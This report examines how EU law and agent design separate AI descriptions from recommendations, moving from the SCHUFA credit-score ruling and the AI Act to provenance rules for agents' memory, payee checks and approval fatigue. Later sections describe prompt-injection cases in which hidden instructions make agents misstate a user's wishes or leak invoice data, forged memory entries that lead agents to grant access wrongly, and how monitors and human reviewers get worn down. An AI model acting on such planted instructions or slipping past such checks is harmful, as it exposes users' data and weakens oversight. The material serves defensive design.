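SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

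The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Court relied on the German court's account that banks refused applicants with a poor score "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023), so its finding that the score was a decision depended on how banks used it.

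The ruling closed a gap. If the bank's refusal were the only decision, the applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA. The bank would have to explain, but it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, as the law firm Matheson notes in *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making under the GDPR*. A bank could also have avoided Article 22 by having an employee approve each refusal, because the decision would no longer be solely automated. Because the ruling treats the score as the decision, the agency has the same duties whether or not an employee approves the refusal.

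Suppose that a bank receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 194 of the 200 people with poor scores and grants loans to 600 of the 800 with good ones. The Court's reasoning favours measuring the bank's reliance on the score by the 97% refusal rate among people with poor scores, since they are the people whom the score harms. Across all applications, the bank's decisions match the scores 79% of the time, which might suggest that employees use a good deal of their own judgement, but that figure includes people with good scores. Even the 97% rate doesn't prove reliance, since careful employees would usually agree with an accurate score.

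The test is also awkward for the agency, because its duties depend on how its customers use its scores. The same score may be a decision at one bank and only information at another. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, observes that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the agency as well as the lender. An agency could ask its customers how they use scores, but it can't easily check their answers.

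The Court left it to the German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception. In February 2025, the Court ruled in a case about the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be. If an agency claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

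In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to list the circumstances in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. Organisations could use the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal doesn't narrow the meaning of "decision", so a score that a bank relies on heavily would still count as a decision.

### Narrow tasks and profiling in the AI Act

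Under the EU's AI Act, the rules for a system depend first on what it is used for. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, marking exams, assessing asylum applications and credit scoring. Systems intended for these uses are normally *high-risk*, so their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep records and make human oversight possible.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on this list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It names four kinds of task, and the Act's preamble gives examples.

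| Exempt task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting documents into categories or finding duplicate applications |
| Improving the result of work that a person has finished | Making the language of a draft more professional |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it | Checking afterwards whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern |
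| Preparing for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

Many of these tasks consist of extracting information. But a system that *profiles* people is always high-risk if its use is on the list. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their health, reliability or performance at work. Such predictions are descriptions, and a system that makes them cannot qualify for the exemption even if it gives no advice.

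Under the EU AI Act, a recruitment program that copies job titles and dates from CVs into a table could be exempt from the high-risk rules. If its developer adds a column that predicts how long each applicant will stay, the program becomes high-risk, even though it still doesn't recommend anyone. The Act therefore treats these two kinds of description differently, which makes sense because a forecast can affect an applicant's future.

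The exemption for preparatory tasks is harder to defend. A translation program that turns "I was threatened" into "I was worried" could lead an official to refuse an asylum seeker protection, even if the official reads the whole file. The requirement that an exempt system not materially influence the outcome ought to exclude such a program. But Article 6(3) appears to treat performing one of the four tasks as enough for the exemption, and the preamble lists translation as an example. A mistranslation could then receive little scrutiny.

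Providers assess their own systems and must document their reasons, though national authorities can overrule them. The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines with practical examples. These guidelines are separate from its 2025 guidelines on what counts as an AI system.

Nobody yet knows how well the exemption works, because the EU has postponed the duties it would remove. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

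The Act treats findings and advice from high-risk systems alike when it addresses automation bias. Providers must enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware of this bias, particularly when the system supplies "information or recommendations" for human decisions.

### How the legal tests compare

These regimes use four main tests, often in combination.

| Test | Clearest example | When someone can apply it | What it can miss |
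|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | TCAS advisories | Before use | Advice worded as a finding |
| Reviewability | The FDA's fourth criterion | Mostly before use | People who could check but don't |
| Actual reliance | SCHUFA | After use has begun | Harm that occurs before anyone studies the users |
| Consequence | The AI Act's list of uses | Before use, as a forecast | Uses that nobody expected |

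The same credit score can be treated differently under different rules. "This person has a 15% chance of defaulting" is worded as a description. A test of reviewability would still call for strict rules, because a bank employee who sees only the number can't review it. Under the SCHUFA test, the score's treatment depends on whether the bank turns down nearly everyone with that score. The AI Act classifies the scoring system as high-risk in any case, because the system profiles people for a listed use.

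Classifying outputs by their form gives the most predictable answers, but it works well only where the designers control every phrase the machine can produce. The FDA's third criterion shows the difficulty with freer outputs, since the number of options on a screen may affect a program's legal status more than the quality of its reasoning does. Classifying outputs by reviewability fits the purpose better, because it depends on whether a person could catch a mistake. Some evidence suggests that the right information helps people do this. In experiments Wickens describes, air traffic controllers coped much better with a first piece of wrong advice if they also had a display of the aircraft's heights.

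People may be able to review an output without doing so. In the United States, an exempt program would keep its exemption even if a hospital's doctors accepted its first suggestion for every patient, as long as its maker intended them to review the suggestions and gave them the means to do so. In the SCHUFA case, the banks were also free to look beyond the score, but the Court gave more weight to how rarely they lent to people with poor scores.

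## Designing separate promotion rules

An accounts department that writes its own rules can combine these legal tests and apply them at several points, because it controls what happens to an output after the agent produces it. An account number usually passes through several statuses before any money moves, and each status lets people or programs do something with it that they couldn't before.

### From draft to payment

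| Step | In the accounts department | What people or programs can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The agent's working notes contain the account number X | Nothing outside the agent's own task |
| Recorded claim | "An email of 3 March gives X as the supplier's account number" | Find the claim and check it |
| Accepted fact | X is in the supplier file | Use X without checking it again |
| Premise of advice | "Pay €40,000 to X on Friday, because the goods have arrived and the price matches the order" | Weigh the advice |
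| Approved advice | The finance manager approves the payment | Send the order to the bank |
| Executed action | The bank transfers the money | Treat the debt as settled |

An account number is only a description until it enters the supplier file. The advice to pay is a new output that carries over any error in the number and adds a judgement about what the company wants. Separate rules therefore matter most before a number enters the supplier file and before a manager's approval turns advice into an order.

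*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) sets out formal rules for steps like these in AI agents' memory. Every stored item has a role, such as observed event, attributed report, hypothesis or unverified retrieval. Promotion creates a new item linked to everything it depends on and leaves the old one unchanged. Nothing that depends on unverified material can become an observed event or an attributed report. Even an authenticated message supports only the claim that somebody said something, much as in Scientist AI's training data. If the email of 3 March turns out to be a forgery, the links show which items relied on it, and each of them loses its standing unless other evidence is enough to support it.

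He and Yu tested the rules on 24 cases they had written by hand. In 19, a system was about to make a statement without adequate support. The rules let none of these statements through without a qualification, and they allowed all five legitimate ones. A simpler rule based on source labels released 18 of the 19. The test used no language model, so it confirms that the program follows its rules but not that the rules would work in a real agent.

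### How memory turns claims into facts

Many agents keep a memory between sessions. A language model rewrites conversations and documents as short statements, and later steps read those statements instead of the originals. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) points out that developers tune such systems for length, speed and ease of retrieval, all of which reward dropping hedges, dates and the names of sources. Without these details, later steps accept a recorded claim as fact even though nobody has checked it.

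In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a passing remark that someone called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both rewrote it as a plain fact in every trial, while a store that kept the original wording never did. Kwon then tested agents that controlled access to a system in which Alice actually had view-only access. When the memory entry stated flatly that she was an administrator, each of five language models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. Attributing the claim to a forged "system of record" made no difference, but adding the word "probably" reduced the rate to between 0 and 40%. The models mostly relied on how confidently the claim was worded. A department therefore can't assume that its paying agent will consider where a number came from just because the record includes that information.

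In a test with mem0, the five models wrongly granted 28 to 52% of requests when the memory was labelled "unverified", compared with 72% without the label. An instruction not to trust the memory stopped the wrongful grants, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When the three models that Kwon tested could also check an official directory, they made the right decision every time. These were small, constructed tests, and the directory was always right.

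The department could also check memories as the agent writes them. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) presents a program that compares each new memory with its source and flags missing hedges, attributions, conditions and dates. On 44 real memories, it caught 19 of the 20 faulty ones, and about one flag in four was a false alarm. It caught only 58% of the faulty memories in a set with deliberately unfamiliar wording. The program relies on word lists, which work well for negation because English has few ways to say "not". They work less well for attribution, which can be worded in many more ways, and the program recognised only about half of the attributions in news articles.

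Lost hedges and sources made up 55% of the faulty memories from conversational hearsay, but only 7% of those from business email. In one labelled set, 27 of 29 faulty memories instead contained details that were not in the source. An optional detector for invented details found 8 of the 27. Such details may be the greater danger for an accounts department, which mostly reads invoices and business email.

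*Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds the separation into the agent's memory. The system stores original passages, search aids and claims as different types, and only a claim with a supporting passage counts as a fact. On a benchmark of questions about very long conversations, it scored 48.3 on average, against 40.7 for the best of five other systems. On a second benchmark, it led in most categories but did worse than some rivals on questions that combine several facts. Neither benchmark measures harm, but the results suggest that an agent with separate types of record needn't be less useful.

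### Conditions for a description

An account number should have a source before it enters the supplier file, and the record should show how it was handled along the way. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it, the level of confidence and any later changes.

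The department also needs to know how often such descriptions are right. For forecasts, this means checking calibration, or whether events happen about as often as predicted. For extractions, staff can compare a sample with the original invoices and count errors in account numbers separately, because an average over all fields would hide them.

An independent check has to use evidence with a different origin. He and Yu treat two items as independent only if they don't trace back to a common source. The invoice, the email it came with and the agent's summary all trace back to the same sender, so they count as one source even when they agree.

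The bank that holds the account is a separate source. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a free check of whether the payee's name matches the account number. According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025), the result is a match, a close match, no match or "verification not possible". If the payer goes ahead after a mismatch, the money still goes to the account number, and the bank isn't responsible for the loss. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* reports 57.4 million requests to its own service by the end of February 2026. In a survey, 68% of people in Latvia had noticed such checks, and half of those said the checks had helped prevent incorrect transfers.

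This catches the common fraud in which a thief keeps the supplier's name and changes the account number. But it shows only who holds the account, and a thief might open one under a very similar company name. Calling the supplier on a phone number already on file also shows whether the supplier asked for the change.

Finally, the fact needs an expiry date. *TRACE* (2026), a system for managing agents' memories, gives the example of a genuine booking confirmation that remains traceable after the booking is cancelled. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that the memory never recorded. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

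An expiry date alone may be too slow to catch important changes. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose that claims about an agent's reliability lapse after a fixed period or as soon as something important changes, whichever comes first. The same rule would suit bank details. A confirmed account number might remain valid for twelve months, but any message about a new account would suspend it immediately.

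### Why accurate facts don't settle what to do

Suppose everything the agent reports about a €40,000 invoice is correct. The account belongs to the supplier, the goods have arrived, and the supplier offers a 2% discount for payment this week. The company has €45,000 in the bank and must pay €30,000 in wages on Friday. Paying now would save €800, but the company would have to borrow €24,200 to cover the wages. One finance director would borrow to get the discount, while another would never let wages depend on a loan. Both can accept every fact and still disagree about the advice, so measuring the agent's accuracy more carefully won't show which of them is right.

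The recommendation should therefore state its goal, such as "to save the discount", so that the director can reject that goal. It should also describe at least one alternative and its consequences.

An agent that has been right about a thousand payments still needs separate authority to spend the company's money. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* argues that explicit rules outside the model must set who may do what, because instructions in a prompt can guide a model but can't enforce anything. If the agent writes "the finance director has approved this", the payment program should ignore that sentence and check the approval system for the director's approval.

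The approver also needs to know whether anyone could undo the action. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that designers choose who must approve an action, while reversibility is a property of the action itself. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring things exactly:

- The system has a full record of the earlier state.
- The person or agent responsible can put that state back without anyone else's help.
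- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

A new entry in the supplier file meets all three conditions if the file keeps old versions and nobody has used the number. A transfer to a thief fails at least two of them. Restoring an old copy can also erase what a colleague has added since.

Classifying actions this way takes judgement. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 software tools into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 were stricter.

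The last condition is that a named person answers for the decision. Hsu and colleagues would record an accountable owner for every agent. Where an agent carries out several steps under supervision, they would have a person approve each important action and see exactly what it will affect. The department should record separately who confirmed the account number and who approved the spending, because a manager can agree that the company owes the money without confirming the account number.

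### What a phone call is worth

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an agent reads each field of an invoice correctly 99% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent. All twelve fields on an invoice are then correct with probability

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

About 114 invoices in every 1,000 contain an error. Most of these errors, such as a misspelt street, cost little, but a wrong account number can cost the whole payment.

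A call to the supplier costs €15 of staff time and, let us assume, always reveals a wrong number. If a wrong number would lose the company an amount L, the call is worthwhile once the chance of a wrong number exceeds 15/L. (This is the same reasoning that sets the threshold for a medical flag.)

| Where the company would use the number | Possible loss | Chance of error above which the call pays |
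|---|---|---|
| One invoice of €200 | €200 | 7.5% |
| One invoice of €40,000 | €40,000 | 0.0375% |
| A supplier record behind 200 payments of €2,000 | €400,000 | 0.00375% |

Storing an account number can therefore justify a stricter check than advice to make a single large payment, even though storing the number isn't a recommendation. It needs a stricter rule than the €40,000 invoice only if the error lasts for more than 20 payments. A supplier that isn't being paid will probably complain, and if it does so after ten payments, the loss is €20,000 and the threshold rises to 0.075%, which is still a hundred times lower than for the €200 invoice.

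If the chance of a wrong number were just the 1% reading error, a call would be worth its cost on any invoice above €1,500. A program can remove most of that risk at almost no cost by comparing the number with the supplier file, so calls are needed only when the number is new or different. In those cases, fraud remains possible however well the agent reads. Calls may also miss some wrong numbers. If they caught only 90%, the threshold for the €40,000 invoice would rise slightly, to 0.042%.

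### Three designs on the same invoices

The simplest design has one check, just before the action. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* recommends this for company software, so that a system has to "decide, validate and then act". A second design checks descriptions and recommendations separately, and a third bases the check on the possible loss.

Suppose the agent comes across 511 new account numbers in a year, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong. One belongs to the regular supplier that will receive 200 payments of €2,000. Ten belong to suppliers with one invoice of €40,000 each, and 500 to suppliers with one invoice of €200 each. At this level of risk, a call is worth its cost when more than €3,000 is at stake. The table assumes that nobody notices a wrong number until all the payments have gone out.

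| When staff call the supplier | Calls | Cost of calls | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before every payment | 710 | €10,650 | €0 | €10,650 |
| Before any new number enters the supplier file | 511 | €7,665 | €0 | €7,665 |
| When the next payment exceeds €3,000 | 10 | €150 | €2,500 | €2,650 |
| When all expected payments to the number exceed €3,000 | 11 | €165 | €500 | €665 |

Checking before every payment wastes 199 calls on a number that staff have already confirmed. They could save the result of the first call, but then the department would need a rule for accepted facts and would no longer have a single check. Confirming each new number once avoids the repeated calls, but it still costs €7,500 for the 500 small invoices and prevents an expected loss of only €500.

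Checks by consequence are the cheapest if the department looks far enough ahead. If it considers only the next payment, it never calls the regular supplier, because each €2,000 payment is below the limit. This design has a larger advantage when staff time is equal. If staff have time for only 11 calls, choosing 11 new account numbers at random would leave an expected loss of about €4,400, compared with €500 if they called about the 11 most valuable.

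None of these checks test whether the advice is right. If the goods on a €40,000 invoice arrived broken, the company could confirm the right account on all 710 calls and still pay a bill it should dispute. A manager could catch that mistake by reading the delivery report, but not by calling about bank details. The kind of output is therefore most useful for deciding what to check, and the possible loss for deciding how much effort to spend checking it.

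There is some experimental support for checking an agent's work before it finishes. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents that made mistakes. 81% preferred checks at calculated points along the way to a single check at the end, and people finished 13.54% faster with the intermediate checks. Someone who finds an error at the end has to trace where it began, correct it and redo everything after it. Their model minimises time and assumes that people can redo the work, so it offers little guidance on irreversible transfers.

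Rules based on an action's consequences did badly in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In a simulated day, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people approved each action. Others set a rule in advance (allow, ask or never) for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automatic review by a model.

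The main reason was that people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules. Yan's categories also separate consequences by type rather than size, so a €5 purchase and a €5,000 one fall under the same rule. The result is weak evidence against the €3,000 limit, but a good reason to doubt any rule that usually sends a busy person another question.

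### Advice relabelled as fact

If a factual claim needs a phone call and a recommendation needs a manager's signature, anyone in a hurry has a reason to word an output so that it gets the easier check. "Pay this invoice today" can become "this invoice is approved for payment today". He and Yu describe how this may happen without anyone intending it. An agent reads a document containing a hidden statement that the user prefers to publish data. The agent's memory summarises this as the user's preference, and in a later session the agent says, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

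The department can block this by accepting only a record from the person concerned as evidence of what that person wants, permits or has approved. "This invoice is approved" then becomes one of the easiest descriptions to check, because the approval system either contains the approval or doesn't.

A true fact that works as advice, such as a report that an invoice is overdue, is harder to handle because it would pass any accuracy check. Limiting the agent to a yes-or-no field for "overdue" removes some of the pressure that wording can add, much as typed outputs limit hidden instructions. More importantly, the payment program should require a manager's approval regardless of the outputs that came before, so that relabelling advice as fact can't bypass that approval.

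### Facts that trigger actions by themselves

A fact can also properly pass its own check and then lead to a payment that nobody has considered. In another of Kwon's tests, agents approved or refused expenses using a remembered budget that was higher than the real one. Although nobody had advised them to approve anything, all five models made wrong decisions in about two thirds of cases.

The remedy is to require the extra manager's approval for any number that a program pays automatically. To apply this rule, the department needs a list of the programs that read each field of the supplier file. The list will go out of date whenever someone connects a new program, so each new connection should require a review of the facts the program will use.

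*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. In one example, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoice data into report.csv, which it then proposes to send to the auditor. The recipient and the sending tool are both permitted, so the problem is visible only in the file's history.

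Their monitor tracks where each file's contents came from, much as CaMeL's labels do. Used as an automatic gate, it reduced the number of runs with a forbidden result from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one small language model, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. The monitor received complete records of the agents' actions. When the researchers removed some of those records, it detected far fewer of the violations that built up over several steps.

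### Reviewers who stop reading

Separate rules usually mean more requests for approval, and people read each one less carefully as the number grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

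Anthropic was promoting the automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an accountant does. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave too little information (some reports involved both). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit or fatigue rather than trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

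If clerks did no better than Anthropic's testers, their approval would be a poor substitute for the phone call. On a €40,000 invoice with a 0.5% chance of a wrong account, the expected loss is €200. A clerk who catches 13.6% of wrong numbers prevents about €27 of it, while the €15 call prevents all of it.

Better information helps reviewers who are willing to read it. Hossain and colleagues had 80 people decide on 12 proposed actions each, half of them forbidden. People who saw an ordinary request approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Those given the user's original instructions and a full log of events approved 32.5%. When the screen also connected the relevant events to the result of the action, people approved 24.2%, but the further drop could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary request, 39 with the log and 33 with the connected version. People with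 more information also approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. Each group had 20 people and half the actions were forbidden, so the study doesn't show how reviewers would behave in an office where fraud is rare.

The department can also ask for approval when the agent proposes a plan, rather than before each action. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans over taste rather than safety, but they evidently read them. A manager might therefore approve a weekly list of payments instead of 400 separate requests, with the reasons and any changed account numbers at the top of the list.

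Hsu and colleagues would treat a claim that people supervise an agent as false if the approval logs show that reviewers approve reflexively. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, so the department could also add an invoice with a false account number to the list every few weeks, with the transfer blocked. It could then count how often the reviewer rejects the invoice.
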